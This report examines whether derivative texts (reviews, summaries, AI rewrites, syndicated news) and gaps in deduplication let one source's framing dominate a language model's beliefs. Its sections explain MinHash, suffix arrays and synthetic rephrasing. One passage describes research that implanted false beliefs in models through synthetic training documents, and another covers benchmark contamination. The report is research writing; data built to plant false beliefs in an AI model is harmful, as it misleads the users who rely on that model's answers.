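# How summaries, reviews and rewrites of one source affect what language models believe

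## The claim, and what is needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, which is also the source of most of what it can tell users about the world. Much of that writing restates other writing. For example, the training data may include an influential book along with reviews, summaries, interviews, student notes and newspaper columns about it. It is an open question whether such restatements give one source more weight in a model's answers than the evidence behind it warrants. The question matters most on contested subjects, such as politics or the risks of AI, where a reader's view depends heavily on what an author treats as the main problem.

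### How a model learns from text

Software first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually a single token, while rare words are split into several. In the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, for example, "undoubtedly" is one token despite its length, but "bestest" is split. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest model.

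Training consists of guessing the next token and correcting the guess. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the training text goes on with "all", the model's error, or loss, is −log 0.44, which is about 0.82 in natural logarithms. Had the text gone on with "that", the loss would have been about 2.53. The average over a stretch of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

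L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then slightly shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. The gradient of a text is the direction and size of the shift the text produces.

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) write the loss for a whole corpus as a sum over documents. Every document enters the sum in the same way, and no term identifies or discounts a document that took its content from another. A trained model might still treat a book review differently from other documents, because a review's wording usually shows that it is a review, and the model could learn to recognize this.

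Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, gives the model most of its knowledge; for the largest K2-Horizon model it covered 15.1 trillion tokens. Midtraining follows. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data. The same K2-Horizon model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with the same training objective as before. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and preference alignment, in which people usually mark the better of two responses and the model is trained to favour it. Users therefore interact with the model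 only after post-training, although most of the text it learned from was in pretraining.

### Source texts, framings and duplicates

A source text is an original work whose claims and framing other texts restate. A derivative text is a summary, review, rewrite, tutorial, translation or report that takes its content mainly from a source text. Lee and colleagues give the example of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Later tutorials, blog posts and forum answers conveyed the same knowledge.

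The idea of framing comes from the study of communication. Entman (1993), quoted in *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), defines framing as picking out some aspects of reality and making them stand out, in a way that favours one account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Some scholars would reserve the word for logically equivalent statements of one fact, such as "nine in ten survive" and "one in ten die". The wider sense, which concerns emphasis, is the relevant one for derivative texts. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) reduces Entman's list to an issue, an evaluation of causes and effects, and a resolution. From here on, framing has a similar meaning. It is what a text treats as the central question, the main cause and the natural remedy, as distinct from the individual facts it states.

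A framing can pass from text to text with almost none of the wording. Suppose a historian publishes a book on why small inland towns lost their people. The cause, on this account, was the closure of the branch railways, and the remedy is to reopen them. A newspaper reviews the book:

> For years planners have wondered where the young people of the interior went. This absorbing history explains that they left when the branch lines shut. The author argues that families will come home if the service is restored.

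A transport blog reviews it too:

> This account of rural decline follows individual railway stations from their final timetable to a boarded-up high street ten years later, then estimates the cost of relaying track. Most other accounts blame farm machinery.

The two reviews have only the words "of", "this" and "years" in common, and the reviewers chose different facts. But both reviewers ask why the towns emptied, name the loss of the railway as the cause and treat new trains as the solution, so someone who read both reviews would get the same story from each.

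Research on training data distinguishes several kinds of repetition. A sentence from the invented book can illustrate them: "The trains stopped in 1964, and the towns began to empty."

| Kind | What the two texts share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Every word, at least over a long passage | "The trains stopped in 1964, and the towns began to empty." |
| Fuzzy duplicate (for a whole document, also near-duplicate) | Most of the words | "The trains stopped in 1964, and soon the towns had begun to empty." |
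| Semantic duplicate | The meaning | "Townspeople started to leave once rail service ended in 1964." |

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a semantic duplicate. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) includes texts with the same meaning but different wording, and translations are the clearest case. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies exercises, and treats a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In one of its pairs, two programs flatten a nested list. One keeps a stack of items still to process and the other calls itself, so the code looks different, but anyone who has learned one can do the task.

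By either standard, most reviews are not duplicates of the book they review, because a review is much shorter, covers only part of the book, and adds an opinion. They are still derivative, since that word describes where a text came from, not how closely it resembles another. Texts can also be similar without one being derived from the other. Two reporters who watched the same vote, for example, may file stories with the same content without seeing each other's work. This makes the claim harder to test, because a measure of similarity alone cannot distinguish 200 texts derived from one source from 200 independent accounts.

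In this report, a model's "belief" is its tendency to assert a claim, or to reason from it, across many differently worded questions. The word implies nothing about inner experience. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not* why a single question is not enough. They trained a model on documents that gave the usual baking temperature for cakes as 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. They then looked for the false figure in tasks that did not ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether implanted beliefs withstood argument, and whether the model's internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. These tests can give conflicting results. A model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when told to criticise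 a text that stated it.

A framing is harder to test than a temperature because there is no correct value to compare the model's answer with. The closest available test is to ask open questions, such as why the inland towns shrank and what the government should do about it, and record which cause and remedy the model gives.

### Four links

The claim that restatement gives a source undue weight breaks into four links:

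1. One source text gives rise to many derivative texts.
2. Those texts survive deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages from training data.
3. The model learns from them cumulatively and does not discount their common origin.
4. The result shows in the model's answers after post-training.

All four have to hold. If filters removed most reviews and summaries, it would not matter how the model learned from the few that remained. And if post-training evened out the model's answers on contested subjects, an imbalance in pretraining would never affect the answers users see.

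A small example helps distinguish the links. Position A, the railway explanation, has 200 texts in the training data, consisting of one book and 199 texts derived from it. Position B holds that farm machinery took away jobs, so people moved to the cities for work. It has 20 texts, written independently of one another. Either position may be true. How much of A's numerical lead ends up in the model depends on how far its 200 texts push the parameters in the same direction.

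The evidence for the links is uneven, and some of it comes from settings fairly far from book reviews. For the second link, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) observes that even after aggressive deduplication, training data keeps near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and web pages that repeat each other's meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard filters over semantic duplicates of test questions that they had found in real training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.87% for one set of programming problems and 0.57% for another. These figures show that comparing wording catches few duplicates once the wording has changed, but they can't be applied directly to essays, because the texts were programming exercises and developers use most of these filters to keep test questions out of training data.

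The third link contains two claims that need separate evidence. Kazdan and colleagues found that in more capable models a text and its translation produce increasingly similar gradients. This supports the claim that the effect is cumulative, since different wordings of the same content can push a model in the same direction. It doesn't show whether a model that could recognise 199 texts as derived from one book would give them less credit. A model might learn the content of all 199 texts thoroughly and still treat it as one historian's view when asked about it.

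For the fourth link, the order of training matters. Slocum and colleagues trained an already post-trained model on 40,000 synthetic documents about the false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The resulting beliefs were often deeply held. But the documents came last, whereas in an ordinary assistant post-training comes after most of the text and could change its effect.

A direct test would need at least two models that differ only in whether their training texts come from a single source. One would train on the book and its 199 derivative texts. The other would train on 200 texts that argue for the same position, with the same variety of wording and the same total length, but that come from separate inquiries. Both would go through the same post-training and answer the same open questions. If both leaned towards position A equally strongly, the shared origin of the first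 model's texts would not have reduced their effect. A third model, trained on the book alone, would show how much the derivative texts had added. No known study has done all of this, though existing studies each test one or two parts of the claim.

### The case for counting repetition

Repetition also carries information. Most books get few reviews or none, so if 199 people restated this one, they presumably thought it important. Some of them may also have known enough to judge whether it was right. If a historian who knows the railway archives recommends the book, that is some evidence that it is right, even if the historian adds no new facts.

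Some people who build training sets act on a similar idea. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares ways of shrinking a large web corpus. Random sampling with duplicates included worked significantly better than removing all duplicates before sampling, which suggests that documents with many copies tend to be of higher quality. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates but records the cluster's size, to allow experiments that give widely copied documents a larger share of training. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) confirms in its own experiments that frequent documents are often better, adds that formal evidence in the literature is limited, and treats frequency as one sign of quality among many.

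The same practice has a limit. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, gives documents from larger clusters more weight but caps the weight for very large ones, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. In the corpus of *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, clusters of a thousand documents or more likewise show mass replication. Beyond some point, another copy is little evidence of a text's quality and may even count against it.

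This evidence is about copies and near-copies, so it doesn't directly test the claim, which is about restatements in new words. It also measures whether a model does better on general tests. That doesn't show whether the most-repeated side of a dispute is right, since a widely copied page may be well written and useful but wrong about the railways.

A deeper version of the objection is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so if people write about position A ten times as often as about position B, a good predictor should predict A ten times as often. That is correct as a forecast of what the next web page will contain. It becomes a problem when a user asks why the towns emptied and takes the answer as a judgement about the towns, because how often a view appears in print is different from how strong the evidence for it is.

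How much evidence the 199 texts add depends on what their writers did. A writer who went back to the station records added evidence, while one who worked from the publisher's summary added none but may still have repeated all of its framing. Position A should therefore get a weight somewhere between what one text would justify and what 200 independent texts would, and anyone who calls a model's answers skewed has to say roughly where.

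## How one source becomes many documents in training data

It is often hard to tell how much of a text its writer took from other sources. Copying is easiest to measure in news, because outlets openly copy stories nearly word for word and a program can count the copies.

### News

A news agency such as the Associated Press sends one story to many newspapers, and the wording can change on the way. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how this happened in the American system. Wire staff edited the stories that member papers sent in, about 100 local bureaus could edit them again, and local papers cut them to fit the page. Syndicates distributed columns in the same way. Newspapers with the same owner also share articles, businesses and public bodies issue press releases, and some governments give outlets a script.

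*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles, which came from 6,877 outlets and dated from 2017 to 2019. The study split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. It then estimated the Jaccard similarity of pairs of articles, which is the number of sequences the two share divided by the number that occur in either. Two articles from different outlets counted as near-copies if they scored about 0.6 or more. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection. If an article had only one near-copy, the sample would usually have missed it.

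The 37,705 linked articles fell into 12,243 groups, so a copied story appeared about three times on average. Most groups spanned two outlets, but 165 spanned 11 to 50. The researchers classified 150 linked pairs, using labels that an AI assistant drafted and two of the researchers checked for a subset. In 52 pairs both articles carried the same agency story, and in 40 the two outlets had the same owner. Another 22 pairs shared other syndicated material, eight reproduced a press release and one came from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were errors caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Removing the boilerplate eliminated most of the errors and left the overall share at 18.9%.

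These figures count only copied articles and leave out rewritten ones. The researchers had three language models rewrite 200 of the articles as a different newspaper might, keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of the rewrites to their originals, though it detected 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and last 30%. Metales and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Lewis and colleagues, which found that most articles in British national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public relations material. That share is much higher, presumably in part because it includes stories that journalists rewrote in their own words.

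Articles that share sentences may still frame a story differently. *Rewrite the News* (2026) traces sentences from foreign agencies into articles by STA, the Slovenian press agency. Most of the reused sentences are in the middle of STA's articles, and most come from the middle of the foreign ones. Only 31 matches link the opening of a foreign article to the opening of an STA article. News stories usually make their main point at the start, so STA's journalists may often have chosen their own angle and borrowed the background.

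### Reviews, encyclopedias, tutorials and translations

By contrast, a book review may keep the book's argument but almost none of its sentences, as the two reviews of the railway book did. Summaries and student notes probably keep even more of the framing, because they are meant to tell readers what the author thinks.

Wikipedia bars original research, so an article there on the decline of the inland towns would have to draw on published work, probably including the railway book and perhaps its reviews. The article might also weaken the book's framing, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to cover the farm machinery explanation as well. A tutorial has less reason to weaken its source's framing. A beginner's tutorial on the transformer, for example, will normally start from the problem that the original paper addressed. A translation keeps almost all of the framing, even though it changes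 nearly every word.

Word-matching programs can't count most of these texts, but they can show who reuses a research paper's wording. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) compares overlapping articles and reports that authors reused text from their own earlier articles about ten times as often as from other people's articles that they cited. Reuse from other people's articles without a citation was about ten times rarer still. Near-copies of an influential paper may therefore come mostly from its own authors, while other researchers restate it in their own words, which these programs can't count.

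Neither this study nor the news study counts the texts derived from one named book or paper. Metales and colleagues point out that their clusters contain similar texts but don't establish who copied whom. To count the texts derived from the railway book, someone would have to search a training corpus for everything written about the towns, then work out where each writer got the material. Citations would settle some cases, but a columnist who had picked up the argument from a radio interview would be much harder to trace. The 199 derivative texts in the example are therefore an assumption, and real books may have far fewer or far more.

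### Pages written with AI

Language models have made rewriting easy. A site owner can ask one to turn the top few search results into a new article that will share little wording with any of them.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 had text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimates come from running AI-text detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from crawls made between 2019 and 2026, and correcting for the detectors' errors, partly by using pages from before 2022, when almost none of the text came from AI.

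This share is an upper limit on AI rewriting and may be well above the true figure, because it includes pages whose human authors only had a model polish their prose, and pages about matters that nobody had written up before, such as a new restaurant's menu. The growth is also uneven. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the sites with the fewest links from other well-linked sites, which are mostly those of small businesses, local groups and individuals. How much of this text ends up in a model's training data depends on how developers choose their pages. The share may be lower in professional news, or may have been until recently. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%.

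### Rewriting by developers

Developers also create derivative texts deliberately. They have a language model rephrase web pages, then train a new model on the output, often alongside the originals. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) traces its version of the technique to WRAP, a 2024 method from Maini and colleagues, and describes two main forms. The rephrasing model either rewrites a page as clear, well-structured prose in the style of Wikipedia or turns it into questions and answers.

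*Nemotron-CC* (2024), which documents a training dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, includes the short prompts it used. The table below applies three of them to the newspaper review of the railway book. The outputs are invented, but they follow the prompts.

| Instruction | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase in high-quality English, as on Wikipedia | "The book attributes the departure of young people from the interior to the closure of branch lines. Its author expects families to return if service resumes." |
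| Ask questions about the text and answer them | "Why did young people leave the interior? They left because the branch lines closed." |
| List the facts and key concepts | "Branch line closures caused young people to leave the interior. Restoring the service would bring families back." |

Developers rephrase training text mainly because good text is scarce. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explains that one pass over a knowledge-rich text isn't enough for a model to absorb it, but many passes over the same words bring diminishing returns and risk overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Rephrasing repeats the content in different words. The team tested this on Wikipedia text with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.76% after ten passes over the original text,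 27.39% after ten passes over a single rephrased version, and 28.94% after one pass over ten different rephrased versions. In the full training run, the developers rephrased each body of text at most twice.

Another reason to rewrite documents is to make low-quality pages more useful for training. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-language model called ELMOD, started with 83.93 billion tokens of text judged to be of poor educational quality. A model rewrote each document as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post, and the rewrites totalled 73.33 billion tokens. Models trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with.

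Other projects work on a much larger scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, rewriting models and source pages, and uses the best combination to build a dataset of 486 billion tokens. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five prompts to web pages of medium-high quality and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English, and discovered after training had begun that its quality filters were giving high scores to some translated advertisements and small talk. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing data for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents using an approach based on *BeyondWeb* (2025). The largest Trinity model drew its training text from a mix of 20 trillion tokens.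 If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about two fifths of it.

Rewriting doesn't favour one source as long as developers treat all pages alike. If they rewrote every text about the inland towns five times, the railway explanation would still have ten times as many texts as the farm machinery explanation. The ratio changes when they choose which pages to rewrite. Suppose a quality filter selects 100 of the 200 railway texts, because many are well-edited reviews, but only 4 of the 20 farm machinery texts, because most are local reports. Five rewrites of each selected text would bring the totals to 700 and 40, and the ratio would rise from 10 to 17.5. A project like ELMOD, which selects the weaker pages, could lower the ratio instead.

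### Whether the framing survives

Developers check rewrites mainly for accuracy and quality. The Kimi K2 team compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source. *RePro* (2025) trains its rewriting model with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the original. These checks probably preserve most framings as a side effect, since a faithful rewrite of a page that blames the railway closures should blame them too. But they don't test for framing, and a rewrite could keep each sentence's meaning while moving the remedy from the last line to the first.

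*Kimi K2* describes prompts for varied styles and "different perspectives", which could change the emphasis more directly if the model took the instruction to mean a different point of view on the subject. A question-and-answer prompt may instead reinforce the original emphasis, because the questions come from the text. A review about why the young people left will produce more questions about why they left, and few about whether the towns' decline was a problem.

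The clearest loss in the invented example is attribution. The original review says that a history "explains" the departures and that its author "argues" for a remedy. The Wikipedia-style version still attributes both claims to the book, while the other two state them as facts. One of the Nemotron-CC prompts tells the model to disregard content without useful facts or knowledge, which could easily include a phrase like "the author argues". This matters for the third link because a bare list of facts about branch lines gives a model no sign that they are second-hand.

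### Duplicates nobody copied

Texts written independently can also match. Spiesberger and colleagues noted this when they searched for duplicates of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its data. They converted each text in 1% of the data from before post-training, and in all the post-training data, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each programming problem, they took the 100 most similar training texts and had another AI model judge whether any was a duplicate.

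Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. When they checked only the most similar text for each problem, the figure was 28.4%. All the problems in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had a duplicate, while the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test, had none. The researchers also found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training. The model's score on those puzzles rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the duplicates are probably the reason.

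To measure the effect of duplicates directly, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates they made of half the items in each of three tests. They did not run this experiment on CodeForces. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the half with duplicates in training and then for the other half. Ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates.

| Test | Before | After exact duplicates | After semantic duplicates |
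|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 |

Rewording did not reduce the benefit on the murder mysteries but removed nearly all of it on the logic puzzles. The model improved just as much on the half of the mysteries it hadn't trained on, so it had learned how to handle that kind of problem, with help from worked solutions by a stronger model. In a more realistic test, duplicates made up 5% of 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 scored 66.4% on the mysteries that had duplicates in the training data and 54.4% on the rest, compared with 50.0% after training on clean data. A second model, Qwen3, also did better on the mysteries with duplicates, but not on the rest. These scores measure skill at exercises, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would adopt a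 book's view of rural decline.

Many of the programming duplicates may have no common source. Thousands of teachers have needed a simple exercise on sorting a list, and there are only so many to write. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that some matches come from such parallel invention rather than from leaked test questions. This also happens in news. When Metales and colleagues examined 150 pairs of same-day articles that their program had not linked, eight pairs were labeled in draft as independent reports of the same event.

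## What deduplication removes and what it leaves

Developers deduplicate training data mainly to save computation and to stop models reciting text. Repeated text can waste computation. In the experiments in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a tenth of the training tokens came from repeated documents. At the most harmful number of repeats, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained on unrepeated text with two thirds of the computation. Neither aim concerns the balance between points of view. Deduplication could improve that balance as a side effect if it removed most of the texts derived from one source, but most methods compare only wording.

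### Identical documents and repeated passages

The simplest method finds identical documents. A program runs each document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, but adding a comma to a text almost certainly changes its number. The program keeps one document for each number.

Hashing takes little computation and removes many copies. *Olmo 3* (2025) is the technical report on the open model that Spiesberger and colleagues searched for test questions. It describes how the developers prepared their training data, Dolma 3. Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007 and often saves the same page many times. Hashing identified 67% of the web documents as copies, and removing them reduced the total from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion.

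The method misses duplicates that differ slightly. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) give the example of two news items that differ only at the start, where one has "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other has "(AP)". To catch such cases, they also used a suffix array to search for repeated passages inside documents.

The program joins all the documents into one long string and lists every suffix, meaning the text from some point to the end. It then sorts the suffixes alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The repeated piece "ana" is easy to find because two neighbours in the list begin with it. In a real corpus, the program looks for neighbours that begin with the same 50 or more tokens (very roughly 40 words) and cuts the repeated passage from one of the documents. Such passages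 made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4, a filtered web corpus, and 19.4% of those in a corpus of news articles. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times in C4.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues justify this method by noting that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote the same source. A long shared passage is therefore good evidence of a common origin, but the lack of one is not evidence of independence.

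Suppose a review of the railway book quotes a long paragraph from it. Suffix-array deduplication may remove the quotation but leave the reviewer's paraphrase, which has the same framing. It may also remove the attribution. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues warn that attribution text often recurs across documents, so removing repeats could teach a model the content without its source, as some AI rewrites do.

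Scattered changes can also get duplicates past the 50-token rule. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) replaced tokens at evenly spaced points in 100-token sequences, and four replacements were enough to avoid detection. Such variants also occur naturally. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences they collected from The Pile, a widely used training corpus, had at least one other version that differed by no more than four tokens. Models memorize these versions nearly as well as exact copies.

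The Olmo 3 team used a looser variant for Dolma 3. It removes repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, along with short unmatched stretches between them, but keeps at least one occurrence of each repeated string. This cut 14% of the remaining text.

### Near-copies and MinHash

For most large corpora, developers use MinHash, a method Andrei Broder published in 1997, to find whole documents that are nearly the same. MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, the measure of shared word sequences that Metales and colleagues applied to news articles. Computing this similarity directly for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long.

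Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the settings they used for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English web text:

1. The program splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences.
2. A hash function gives each sequence a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in the document.
3. The program repeats this with 112 different hash functions, so each document ends up with 112 numbers.
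4. It divides the numbers into 14 buckets of eight. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket.

The second step works because each sequence in the two documents' combined set is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two documents' smallest numbers match only if the sequence with the smallest number overall occurs in both. The chance of a match is therefore the share of the combined set that the documents have in common, which is their Jaccard similarity, s.

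All eight numbers in a bucket agree with probability s⁸, so the bucket fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸, and all 14 buckets fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. In general, with b buckets of r numbers each, the probability that the program catches a pair is:

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

For a pair with s = 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.10 and (1 − s⁸)¹⁴ is about 0.23, so the program catches the pair about 77% of the time. At s = 0.85 it catches 98.8% of pairs, at s = 0.5 only about 5%, and at s = 0.2 about 4 in 100,000. The buckets also save work, because the program only has to consider documents that agree in some bucket. This part of the method is called locality-sensitive hashing.

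Other settings move or sharpen the cut-off. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues used 9,000 hashes in 450 groups of 20, which by the same formula catches more than 99% of pairs at s = 0.8 and about 4 in 10,000 at s = 0.5. They then checked each candidate pair by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also used 9,000 hashes, and removed repeated passages as well. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a corpus deduplicated using sequences of 13 words and a threshold of 0.8.

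### A light edit, a summary and a review

We can estimate where different derivative texts fall on this scale. A 600-word news story contains 596 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters the five sequences that include it. Ten scattered changes therefore leave 546 shared sequences out of 646 distinct sequences across the two versions, so s is 0.845. The table applies FineWeb's settings to this case and some others, assuming that no sequence occurs twice in one text.

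| Pair of texts | s | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| A 600-word story and a version with 10 scattered words changed | 0.845 | 98.5% |
| The same story and a version with 40 scattered words changed | 0.50 | 5% |
| The same story and a version cut to its first 300 words | 0.50 | 5% |
| A 3,000-word essay and a 600-word summary made up entirely of its sentences | At most 0.20 | About 4 in 100,000 |
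| The same essay and a 1,000-word critical review that quotes 150 words of it | At most 0.04 | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| The two reviews of the railway book | 0 | None |

MinHash reliably catches lightly edited copies, but it usually misses those with one word in fifteen changed. SlimPajama's deduplication compares longer sequences, so it also misses copies with fewer changes. Each changed word alters up to 13 sequences, so even the version with ten changes would score about 0.64, well below SlimPajama's threshold.

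Jaccard similarity depends on length as well as wording. The score for two texts can't exceed the length of the shorter one divided by the length of the longer, so deduplication will miss a short summary of a long work even if every sentence is copied from that work. A 1,000-word summary of an 80,000-word book can score at most slightly more than 0.01. A summary in the writer's own words would score close to zero, as would most reviews, whether they praise the book or attack it.

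FineWeb's clustering lets the method catch somewhat more duplicates than you would expect from these figures. If documents A and B both match C, FineWeb puts all three in one cluster and keeps only one, even if A and B never matched each other. A chain of lightly edited versions can therefore connect two quite different versions of an agency story, but independent reviews of a book rarely form such a chain.

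*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, compares MinHash with a method that avoids the problem of length. This method uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which word sequences have already occurred anywhere in the corpus, and drops a document if most of its sequences are already in the record. It could remove the summary made of copied sentences, provided the essay was processed first. A reworded summary would still remain in the corpus, because its sequences would be new.

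Deduplication methods also differ in how many duplicates they miss. *LSHBloom* (2024) compared several methods and found that the paragraph-matching method behind Dolma, an earlier version of Dolma 3, caught fewer than 40% of the duplicates. DCLM's method caught more, but when duplicates were rare it also flagged many texts that were not duplicates. MinHash had one of the best overall balances between missing duplicates and wrongly flagging other texts.

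### What happens in open corpora

Many copies can remain in a corpus even after good deduplication, because developers often deduplicate one part of the data at a time. They usually do this to save computation, but the FineWeb team found that deduplicating across the whole corpus could also give worse results.

Penedo and colleagues started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which held roughly 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They first ran MinHash across all the snapshots, working from newest to oldest and removing from each one any text that had already appeared in a newer one. Some of the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained overall. A model trained on a sample of this text did little better than one trained on text with no deduplication. When the team instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model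 trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb.

To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a single snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that had survived the first procedure and another on the text it had removed. The removed text produced the better model, and the surviving text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online and turn up again in later snapshots, so the procedure had deleted them from the old snapshot and kept pages that did not reappear. Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and may do harm when it removes clusters of fewer than about 100. They also tried lighter methods across all the snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address, but each gave worse results than stopping after the separate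 deduplication.

These tests are limited, as the team explains, because the models trained on 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of what was available. A page with 96 copies would have appeared in that sample fewer than twice on average. A large model using the whole corpus would train on it far more often.

FineWeb's procedure therefore gives extra weight to pages that stay online longer. Suppose a newspaper's review of the railway book has been online since 2013, while a local report on farm machinery was taken down after a few months. The review could appear in dozens of snapshots and the report in one. The review would then appear in the corpus dozens of times, even though nobody had copied either text.

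DCLM's developers also deduplicated the corpus in separate portions, or shards. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* attributes this to engineering constraints and notes that the finished corpus contains many exact and fuzzy duplicates. SlimPajama's developers instead compared texts both within and between sources, which required new software because the standard version ran out of memory.

Dolma 3 combines the approaches. After removing identical documents, the Olmo 3 team divided the rest into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each. They then checked the actual Jaccard similarity of pairs within each cluster and kept the most recently crawled document. This step removed another 23% of the documents. But it compared documents only within a shard, so near-copies could survive in different shards. A story with 320 near-copies spread evenly over the shards would still have 32. The team also ran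 MinHash on 160 million academic PDFs and removed only 2.3% of them. That figure is low because such documents seldom have near-copies, and it doesn't measure how often they restate one another's arguments.

### When copies count in a document's favour

The FineWeb result fits the earlier evidence that widely copied documents are often worth training on. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* got that evidence by training models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens chosen from DCLM in different ways. The table gives their average score on 22 tasks and their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25.

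| How the researchers chose the text | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates across the corpus, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random with duplicates included | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The first method kept many copies of the same documents and did worst, so training on the extra copies was harmful. The last method kept only one copy of each document and threw away more than 96% of the corpus, yet it did about as well as random sampling or better. Documents that had been copied were more likely to be useful.

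Some developers remove duplicates and then repeat the documents that had them. *FineWeb2* describes a 2024 scheme by Tang and colleagues. A document with up to five duplicates appears three times, one with up to 100 appears five times, one with up to 1,000 appears eight times, and one with more than 1,000 appears ten times. The FineWeb2 team thought this scheme repeated the most copied pages too often, since those pages were generally of lower quality in their data.

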